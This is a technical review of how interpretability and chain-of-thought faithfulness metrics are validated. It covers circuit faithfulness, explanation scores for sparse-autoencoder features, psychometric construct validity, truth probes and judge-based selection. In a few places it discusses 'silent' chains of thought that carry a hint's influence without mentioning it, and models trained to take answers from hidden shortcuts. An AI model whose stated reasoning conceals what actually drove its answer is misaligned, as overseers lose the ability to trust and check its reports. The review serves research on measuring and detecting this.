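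The comparison by Seth and colleagues raises the same question in a pretrained model. CD-T had the best score under zeros, but its 15 highest-rated components included none of the 15 in the published circuit for the name task. The two lists differ partly because they contain different kinds of component. The published circuit contains only attention heads, which move information between words, while 12 of CD-T's 15 were layers that process each word separately. The researchers who found the published circuit had treated those layers as part of the background.

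Mueller and colleagues compared more directly how well methods match a model's behavior and how well they find a known circuit. One method in their benchmark measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, without approximation. It had the best score of any method for matching GPT-2's behavior on the name task. In a model trained to perform the same task with a known circuit, it had an AUROC of 0.28 for picking out the circuit's connections, while random guesses got 0.44. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that having fewer examples hurt the method, so the results are a reason to suspect that a faithfulness score can prefer the worse circuit, but they don't demonstrate it.

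Even careful analysis by hand can leave the mechanism in doubt. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, and a third that found both were partly right. It also cites work arguing that several distinct circuits can match the same behavior equally well. If so, no score based on behavior alone can distinguish between them.

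The edited *InterpBench* circuits would allow a stricter test than the one Geng and colleagues ran. Researchers could count how many of the program's own links remain in each circuit and check whether the faithfulness score falls as that number falls. The criterion would then be the mechanism itself, which does not depend on any choice of replacement.

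## Do scores for feature explanations depend on the explanations?

A feature's explanation is usually a phrase or a sentence. Researchers can't run it the way they run a circuit, so they test whether a language model can use it to predict when the feature is active.

Most of the features now explained this way come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts. If x is the list of activations at one token, the SAE approximates it as

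x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. An SAE can have tens of thousands of directions, but training keeps nearly all the z's at zero for any one token. The SAE's encoder calculates the z's, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and hope that it matches a single concept.

### How researchers score an explanation

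One language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes an explanation, such as "names of months". Another model then uses the explanation in one of three tests:

- In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature.
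- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing, which cost at least five times less than simulation. It compared their scores and simulation's with human scores and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. For image models, a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) supports a similar score as a measure of how good explanations seem to people. But that score did not correlate with the standard measures of SAE interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with each other.

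Agreement with people supports the scores, but it doesn't show that a well-explained feature reflects anything the network has learned.

### Removing the property

Adebayo and colleagues raised a similar problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps. The maps still looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the image whatever the classifier has learned.

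The random classifier is a null baseline, a comparison that lacks the property being measured. A score is evidence of a property only if it is more likely when the property is present than when it is absent:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score given property) / P(score given no property)

Suppose 80% of meaningful features score above 0.8, but only 20% of meaningless ones do. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds that a feature is meaningful by four. If 80% of meaningless features also score above 0.8, the odds don't change.

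A null baseline tests only the property that it removes. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations may still follow simple patterns that a sentence can describe correctly. Shuffling the explanations among the features breaks the match between each explanation and its feature but leaves the network unchanged. A score could therefore be just as high for random networks as for trained ones and still depend heavily on the explanations.

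### Features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fit SAEs to the trained models and to copies with random weights, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the explanations. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector in place of every token, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

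In the largest model tested, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

The control shows that the score falls when a feature's activity has no consistent relation to the words. But even a random network gives a word similar activations each time it appears. In one untrained network, the three strongest examples for one feature all contained "trainers", and those for another all contained "papers". Such features are easy to explain, because the explanation only has to name the word.

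To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the feature. Entropy was generally lower in the random networks than in the trained ones, where it rose in later layers. The random networks' high-entropy features tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still well explained.

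Defenders of SAEs had made a similar argument about an early version of the paper. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant compares such findings to a study that used a dead salmon to question brain-imaging research. One reply blames the evaluation method and predicts that features from random networks would be much worse in quality than those from real ones. Another points out that the random networks' sample features were all single-token features. It also cites a 2023 Anthropic test on a small random network, which produced many single-token features and others that the researchers couldn't interpret.

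This defends the features better than it defends the scores. If a feature for the word "trainers" scores as well as one for an abstract concept, researchers can't tell from a high average whether an SAE has found any abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues say only that the average score is insufficient evidence, without claiming that SAEs fail to capture what trained networks have learned.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

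In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features were known to be 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. They counted a feature as recovered if the SAE had learned a direction whose cosine similarity with it was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

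Three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and nearly all of those were common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, did better. An SAE can therefore rebuild its input fairly well using the wrong directions.

How far this applies to SAEs in general depends on how realistic the data are. Heap and colleagues tried an easier problem, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. Their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly with the right settings. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 directions per dimension because real SAEs are often that large, but nobody knows how many features a real network has.

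The artificial data contained no text to explain, so the researchers tested explanation scores by training SAEs with 73,728 directions on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the best of three random baselines.

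That baseline was only partly random. Each decoder direction started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but the encoder could learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a particular true feature. But it can reach about 0.6 with nearly any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

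The encoder also matters more than the decoder here, because it determines when a feature is active, which is what the explanation has to predict. The most relevant baseline is therefore the one with a random encoder, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The explanation score therefore fell when the researchers removed most of what it measures. Still, 30% is a lot for random features when guessing would score 0.5, and it fits the warning by Sharkey and colleagues that people can find plausible themes in arbitrary directions.

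Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a single feature could identify a concept, such as positive sentiment, and whether changing features could edit a fact. The random baselines came close on both tests, but the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

### Scoring without the explanation

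In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how high a score can get without using the explanation. Chen examined the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The tests covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small.

A typical test has twenty passages that activate the feature and five that don't. Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the token where the feature is most active, which ends up ninth 91.3% of the time. The marks go on the most active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In the other passages, a program chooses which tokens to mark using the same random seed every time, so the marks fall in the same places in each passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

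Here is an invented pair of passages for a feature explained as "names of months", treating each word as one token:

| Passage | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The committee agreed to postpone its vote until «March» because three members were traveling and could not | Yes |
| She bought «a» small blue «bowl» from the market and carried «it» home in her «old» bag | No |

The scorer is supposed to recognize that March is a month and a bowl isn't, but it could get both answers right just by checking whether the ninth word is marked. That check would work equally well if the explanation said "kinds of cheese".

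Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages accepted and the share of other passages rejected. Always answering yes scores 0.5. The ninth-token rule reached 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969, because the activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and the others 3.6.

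Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead scattered at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is not a significant lead. The counting rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on where those marks fall.

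Other scoring systems reveal the answer in different ways. When Chen built tests with a current version of delphi, a scoring program, the software marked the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. In OpenAI's 2023 simulation data, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in that order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut.

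Researchers could remove the clue from fuzzing by copying the marks from activating passages onto non-activating ones. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks would then beat 0.5 on average, but does not build such a test.

Chen is affiliated with an organization called Dimension Gate and also tested Jev, a commercial scoring model from TypeSafe AI. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, which matters because a paper that criticizes existing scorers and then reports good results for a commercial one could benefit that scorer's maker. The comparison of 0.979 with 0.838 doesn't involve Jev, which also scored below both rules when Chen tried it on fuzzing.

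### Inflated scores, wrong rankings or meaningless features?

The strongest conclusion is that the absolute scores are less impressive than they look. An accuracy of 0.838 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can reach 0.979.

The language models may not have used the same clue. Across 50 features, Chen found 16 passages for which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. Three language models each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages whose ninth token was unmarked, and rejected all 5 non-activating passages whose ninth token was marked. This suggests that the models were judging the words, though the sample is small. They may still have used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat higher on features for which counting worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3).

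The clue is a bigger problem for scorers trained on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, but an identical model trained without explanations reached 0.438. On passages cut at random positions, the correlation for the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

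Jev did much better on the randomly cut passages. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on a single position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the scores can depend heavily on the explanations, at least when the answer can't be inferred from the layout of the passages.

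It is less clear whether the clue also puts features in the wrong order, because the ranking would stay the same if the clue raised every score equally. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages, and 44 of 49 features scored lower on the randomly cut ones. The two sets also differed in passage length and in the share of activating passages, so the clue may not explain the whole drop.

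Chen's preregistered test did not show that the clue had reordered the features. Jev's two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the Neuronpedia scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the strength of the position clue. But the test could have missed a moderate distortion. When Chen ran the test on artificial rankings that mixed the clue with the scores from the randomly cut passages, it detected a problem only once the clue had a weight of about 60%.

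There is better evidence that rankings are unreliable for another reason. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two language models and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that the differences between features are mostly noise. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

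| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed the simulation and detection scores, but it reordered the fuzzing scores. With a new random draw of passages, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets of ten would, which for 250 features is less than one feature on average. The average scores stayed fairly stable, so looking only at them would have missed the problem.

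Van der Ben and colleagues measured whether the rankings repeat, so their results can't show which ranking is correct. The instability may also depend on the scorer. Splitting each of Chen's sets of passages in half suggested that Jev's rankings could correlate at about 0.9 despite noise, which is far more stable than what van der Ben and colleagues found.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the features are meaningless. If SAEs found only patterns in the text, it would be hard to account for the varied, well-explained features in Heap and colleagues' trained networks. The artificial data show that SAEs can miss most of the true features, but the ones they find may still be meaningful. Chen tested the method researchers use to score explanations, and a flawed method can't show whether a feature is good or bad.

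One response is to score features without explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, in which a scorer tries to find the one passage that doesn't activate a feature among several that do. This avoids penalizing a good feature for a badly written explanation. But a feature active only on "trainers" would probably score high, so researchers would still need to run the test on random networks to know what a high score means.

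## What do psychology's methods for validating tests add?

Scoring the features of random networks tests one prediction, that an explanation score should fall when a network has learned nothing. Psychologists developed a general method for choosing and testing such predictions because many of the properties they measure, such as anxiety, have no agreed criterion.

### Predictions in place of a criterion

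Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss a test for "compulsive rigidity" that records whether a patient counts the dots in a figure. A psychologist might check it against a psychiatrist's ratings. But suppose the psychiatrist rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no reason to treat the rating as the standard. If the test and the ratings agree, it is sensible to conclude that they measure something in common. Faithfulness ratings from an LLM judge have much the same problem, since the judge may rely on signs no better than those used by the metric being checked.

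Cronbach and Meehl call this kind of property a construct. They define it by its place in a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other properties and to things people can observe. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them.

In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety, a critic could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher therefore looks at what else the scores correlate with. They correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly students think after painful electric shocks. They are almost unrelated to social class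 and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

For a chain-of-thought faithfulness metric, researchers might write down predictions like these before collecting any data:

- The score falls when training teaches a model to take its answers from a hidden shortcut.
- It stays the same when someone rewords a chain without changing its content.
- It predicts whether changing a stated reason will change the answer.
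- It is unrelated to the chain's length among equally difficult questions.

A metric could pass any one of these tests for the wrong reason, but it is much harder to see how a score that measured only length or fluency could pass all four. For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different behaviors.

The method works only if people agree on the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. Researchers disagree in a similar way about silent chains of thought, which carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava would approve of a metric that gave these chains high scores, but Barez and colleagues would count those scores as errors.

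When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. The same three explanations were possible when KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the test or the theory, but require new data to test the revision. By that rule, reversing a step-removal score after seeing the labels creates a new metric, which has to be validated from the beginning.

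A metric can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, a theory of moving molecules explained why mercury expands with heat. A faithfulness metric might likewise become more trustworthy than the LLM judges that first supported it, but disagreeing with them would not be evidence of this. The metric would need its own record of consistent, successful predictions.

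### Does the property have to cause the score?

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats every kind of evidence about a test as evidence about what its scores mean. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test, so the same metric could be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity, which suggest questions like these for a chain-of-thought metric:

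| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test cases cover the different ways a chain can be unfaithful? |
| Substantive | Do chains get high or low scores for the reasons the theory gives? |
| Structural | Does the scoring formula combine its parts as the theory says they combine? |
| Generalizability | Does a score mean the same thing for other models and tasks? |
| External | Does the score go along with some measures, and not with others, as predicted? |
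| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? |

Scores can go wrong in two main ways. First, a test can be too narrow. The hint test covers only causes that researchers inserted, so it is too narrow to measure faithfulness in general. Second, scores can depend on something irrelevant. Messick gives the example of a subject knowledge test with hard-to-read questions, which lower the scores of poor readers. Similarly, an LLM judge that misses roundabout acknowledgments of a hint lowers the scores of models that write them. Irrelevant features can also raise scores, such as when the position of a marked word gives away the answer in a test of feature explanations.

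In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this tradition relies too much on correlation and meaning. They propose that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they reduce the question to whether the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true, which makes validity a fact about the test that doesn't depend on the evidence collected.

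Shoe size illustrates the objection. Among schoolchildren, it correlates with reading ability, vocabulary and years of schooling because all four increase with age. It is presumably almost unrelated to eye color. Someone who checked only these correlations could mistake shoe size for a reading test, even though reading ability has no effect on shoe size.

AI researchers can sometimes change the attribute they want to measure, which psychologists often can't do. Liu, Zhang and Lei, for example, introduced hidden dependence into a model and checked that their unfaithfulness score changed in response. Researchers who do this still have to make sure that they have changed the attribute as well as the score. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests. If coaching raises a pupil's score without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

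By the causal standard, a step-removal score is a reasonable measure of how much an answer depends on the written steps, because that dependence directly produces the score. It is harder to tell whether the score measures faithfulness, because faithfulness may not be a single attribute. Disclosing an influence and passing it on to the answer are different properties, and a chain can have either without the other. If "faithfulness" names several properties, no single property can be the cause of the scores.

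Freiesleben (2026) compares these accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Freiesleben argues that the causal account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors such as addition. But the paper is about benchmarks of ability, and the objection is weaker for an internal diagnostic with a narrow target. Researchers can specify which signal has to pass from the chain to the answer, block it, and see whether the score changes.

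### Two properties measured in two ways

Any score depends on both the property being measured and the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reanalyze a study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other as well as how courteous and honest they were.

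The word-association scores were also unreliable, which lowers any correlation with them. To estimate the correlation without measurement noise, we can divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.82 and 0.28:

0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.27

Even the corrected figure is far below 0.74.

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same property should correlate across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different properties should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity).

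Suppose researchers want to measure faithfulness and answer accuracy for several hundred chains of thought. An LLM judge without the answer key rates how faithful each chain is and how likely its answer is to be correct. The step-removal score gives a second measure of faithfulness, and the average probability of the correct answer over the same deletions gives a second measure of accuracy. With invented numbers, the matrix might look like this, with reliabilities in parentheses:

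| | Judge: faithfulness | Judge: accuracy | Removal: faithfulness | Removal: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Removal: faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Removal: accuracy | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.90) |

These numbers support both faithfulness measures, because they pass the four checks that Campbell and Fiske propose:

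- The two measures of each property agree well across methods (0.60 and 0.65).
- They agree better than measures that share neither property nor method (0.15 and 0.20).
- They also agree better than measures of different properties by the same method (0.35 and 0.30).
- The relationship between the properties looks similar however the researchers measure it. Here it is always weakly positive, although this check is more informative with three or more properties.

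The next table shows two less encouraging results.

| Pair of measures | Shared method | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: judge and removal | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy: judge and removal | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Judge: faithfulness and accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Removal: faithfulness and accuracy | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Judge's faithfulness and removal's accuracy | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Judge's accuracy and removal's faithfulness | 0.10 | −0.45 |

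In the "shared method" column, the judge's faithfulness ratings correlate strongly with its own accuracy ratings (0.80) but hardly at all with the other measure of faithfulness (0.15). The judge may be giving chains that read well high marks on everything. Adding more judges would not reveal this. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity, so the close agreement Bhatia and colleagues found among five LLM judges is evidence of reliability.

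In the last column, the two faithfulness measures correlate at −0.40. Both could still have a weak positive correlation with faithfulness, so this doesn't show that one of them is inverted. If two measures correlate at r, they can't both correlate above √[(1 + r)/2] with the same property. For −0.40 the limit is 0.55, so at least one of the measures is mediocre or worse, but we can't tell which from this correlation alone.

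In the same column, the step-removal measure of faithfulness correlates negatively with both measures of accuracy, so it may fall whenever a model can get the right answer without its chain. If accuracy, as measured by step removal, were the only link between the two faithfulness measures, we would expect them to correlate at 0.45 × −0.50 = −0.23. Accuracy would account for a little over half of the observed −0.40. The rest could come from noise in the accuracy measure or from a further problem with one of the faithfulness measures.

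Cronbach and Meehl show how to use such correlations to set rough limits on how much of a test's variance reflects what it is meant to measure. If faithfulness is by definition independent of accuracy, a correlation of −0.50 between the step-removal score and accuracy means that at least 25% of the score's variance is irrelevant to faithfulness.

A real matrix would take little work to produce. Angdembay and colleagues already had step-removal scores, a judge's faithfulness ratings and the correct answers for the same chains, so they would mainly need to ask the judge about accuracy and rerun the deletions. However, the matrix would rule out only the alternatives it included. For example, showing that a score differs from accuracy does not show that it differs from length or confidence.

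### Validity criteria for truth probes

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closest to applying these methods to an internal diagnostic. It studies truth probes, which use a model's activations to tell whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers usually train these probes on labels that describe the world. For example, the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo is labeled false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no view either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added a third label, "neither", and built examples from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago."

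They list five validity criteria:

- Correlation: the probe labels new statements correctly when they resemble those it was trained on.
- Generalization: it also works on other subjects, such as medicines instead of cities.
- Manipulation: moving the activations along the direction the probe has found changes the model's output.
- Locality: the change mainly affects the words that make the statement true.
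- Selectivity: in research on probes, this usually means that a probe responds to the intended property and not to unrelated signals.

They tested manipulation and locality together. Given "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the activations along the probe's direction and then against it. They recorded how each push changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. If Δ is such a change, the effect is

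(Δ correct, along − Δ correct, against) − (Δ random, along − Δ random, against)

If the two pushes change the correct ending by 0.5 and −0.3, and the random ending by 0.2 and −0.1, the differences are 0.8 and 0.3, so the effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Subtracting the random ending's difference removes any general disturbance that affects all words equally.

Across 16 models and three data sets, the average effect (in units of the leftover variation) was 0.44 for the paper's own probe, 0.41 for a probe called TTPD, and 0.16 for a simpler one. TTPD was much worse than the paper's probe at labeling statements, especially on new subjects. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes without being a good guide to what the model treats as true. However, the labeling task was harder for TTPD, because it was trained only on true and false statements and could answer "neither" only by abstaining.

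The "neither" examples may also be flawed, because they all contain invented words while the true and false statements contain real ones. A probe could pick them out by detecting unfamiliar names. It would also pass the generalization test, because all three data sets use the same construction, or share a method in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Statements that pair real but obscure cities with countries would be a better test, although researchers would then have to establish which of these facts each model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their substitutes need further validation.

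The manipulation criterion tests a different causal relationship from the one Borsboom and colleagues propose. They ask whether the property causes the score, while steering a model tests whether the direction the probe reads affects the model's output. Researchers could test whether the property causes the score by teaching a model that a city is in a different country and checking whether the probe's score changes.

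### Tests of ability and personality

Most other recent work that applies these ideas to language models is about what the models can do or how they answer questionnaires. Its methods and warnings can still be useful for internal diagnostics, but it doesn't validate any of those diagnostics.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. Standard factor analysis of ability benchmarks tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly tracks the size of the language models. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On a large set of public results, this statistical model fit better than standard factor analysis and did not produce the dominant factor.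 It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

A similar factor could easily appear among faithfulness metrics. Suppose five metrics each correlate at 0.8 with model size and are otherwise unrelated. Any two would correlate at 0.64, and a single component would account for 71% of the variance in all five. Someone might call that component "faithfulness" even though it reflected only model size.

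*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies that give psychological tests to language models. In one example, models seemed to have stable moral preferences, but many of these reversed when researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Models have also agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical patterns that researchers mistake for real psychological properties. Drawing on Borsboom and colleagues, Lin argues that even good statistics don't establish what, if anything, the score refers to in the model.

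The same doubt applies to internal metrics, but researchers can do more to address it because they can change the computation directly. Their main disadvantage is that they have no established theory of faithfulness to start from. For reasoning ability, Freiesleben recommends starting from such a theory, one of human cognition that relates reasoning to abilities such as working memory.

### What disagreement between metrics means

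*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that faithfulness metrics disagree about explanations that assign importance to each input of a classifier for tabular data. This left users unsure which explanations to trust.

Wang and colleagues found weak agreement among their own metrics for chains of thought. Besides their causal score, which measures the effect of deleting the features active both with and without a chain, they computed three measures of how much the two sets of active features overlap. All three correlated weakly at best with the causal score, and in some early layers the correlations were negative. By the best of the three measures, cases with above-median overlap had an above-median causal effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

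Differences in method are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because all four scores use the same activations and the same sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap measures a kind of self-consistency that is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for why two measures fail to agree: one measure is bad, both are bad, or the property is not a single thing. Wang and colleagues' conclusion is an example of the third.

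The choice of cases may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This keeps changes of answer from confusing the results, but it also excludes the cases where the chain made the most obvious difference. Campbell and Fiske warn that narrowing the range of cases can weaken correlations. Repeating the comparison on the excluded questions would show how much this matters, although the causal score would need a new definition for cases where the two answers differ.

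Agreement between two metrics can also mislead. If both fall when a model already knows the answer, they will agree regardless of how faithful its chains of thought are. A matrix can reveal this only if it includes a measure of that knowledge and at least one method whose scores don't depend on it. An LLM judge and a human annotator are a poor pair of methods because both only read the text.

Factor analysis needs many cases, and when the claims are about models, each model is one case. With 12 independent models, two metrics would have to correlate at about 0.58 for the correlation to be significant at the 5% level. If the 12 are variants of four base models, the effective number could be close to four, and the threshold would rise to about 0.95. The 16 models in the study of truth probes belong to four families and include a chat version of every base model. Adding more fine-tuned copies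 would add little evidence.

A weak theory causes a different problem, because it can accommodate almost any result. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale on which professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone both scored high. The theory behind the scale was sketchy, but they say clinicians familiar with it would have readily predicted both results. Faithfulness researchers can't yet make such predictions reliably. If deleting steps changes the answer more for faithful chains than for unfaithful ones, they can say the model was relying on its reasoning. If it changes the answer less, they can say the model understood the problem well enough to fill the gap. Both explanations are plausible, so neither result tests the theory unless researchers predict in advance which chains will behave in which way.

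## How does the intended use change what must be shown?

People want faithfulness metrics for at least four purposes. Each depends on a different comparison, so a metric can serve one purpose well and fail at another.

| Use | What the metric has to compare | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Averages of different models | Several models in a known order |
| Flagging single transcripts | Transcripts from one model, against a cutoff | Detection and false-alarm rates at a realistic frequency |
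| Choosing among candidate outputs | Answers to the same prompt | A gain over choosing at random |
| Serving as a training target | Outputs before and after training | An outside measurement that improves along with the score |

### Right about models, wrong about transcripts

Suppose a metric should be higher for chains of thought that disclose a hint. Three hypothetical models write 100 chains each, and all the chains from the same model get the same score.

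| Model | Disclosing chains | Their score | Silent chains | Their score | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 20 | 0.30 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The average scores rank the models correctly, but within each model, every silent chain outscores every disclosing one. Someone who used low scores to find model A's silent chains would flag the disclosing ones instead. Pooling the 300 chains hides this by raising the AUROC from 0 within each model to 0.64, because most of the disclosing chains come from model A, whose chains all score high.

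Conversely, a metric might separate silent from disclosing chains well within each model, but give one model higher scores throughout because that model is more confident. The metric's average scores could then rank the models wrongly, and a cutoff chosen for one model would not work for another.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A developer can also sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 rated the general quality of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its ratings with reference scores supplied with the data.

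The ratings and reference scores correlated at 0.47, which many developers would accept. Yet the judge picked the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. Recovery was 21.0%.

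The correlation was misleading because some prompts get poor responses from every model, and the judge can notice this without being able to tell the responses apart. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines agreement between prompts and agreement within them:

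r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

For r to equal 0.47, r_between must be about 0.53. Agreement about prompts then contributes 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement about responses to the same prompt contributes the other 0.06.

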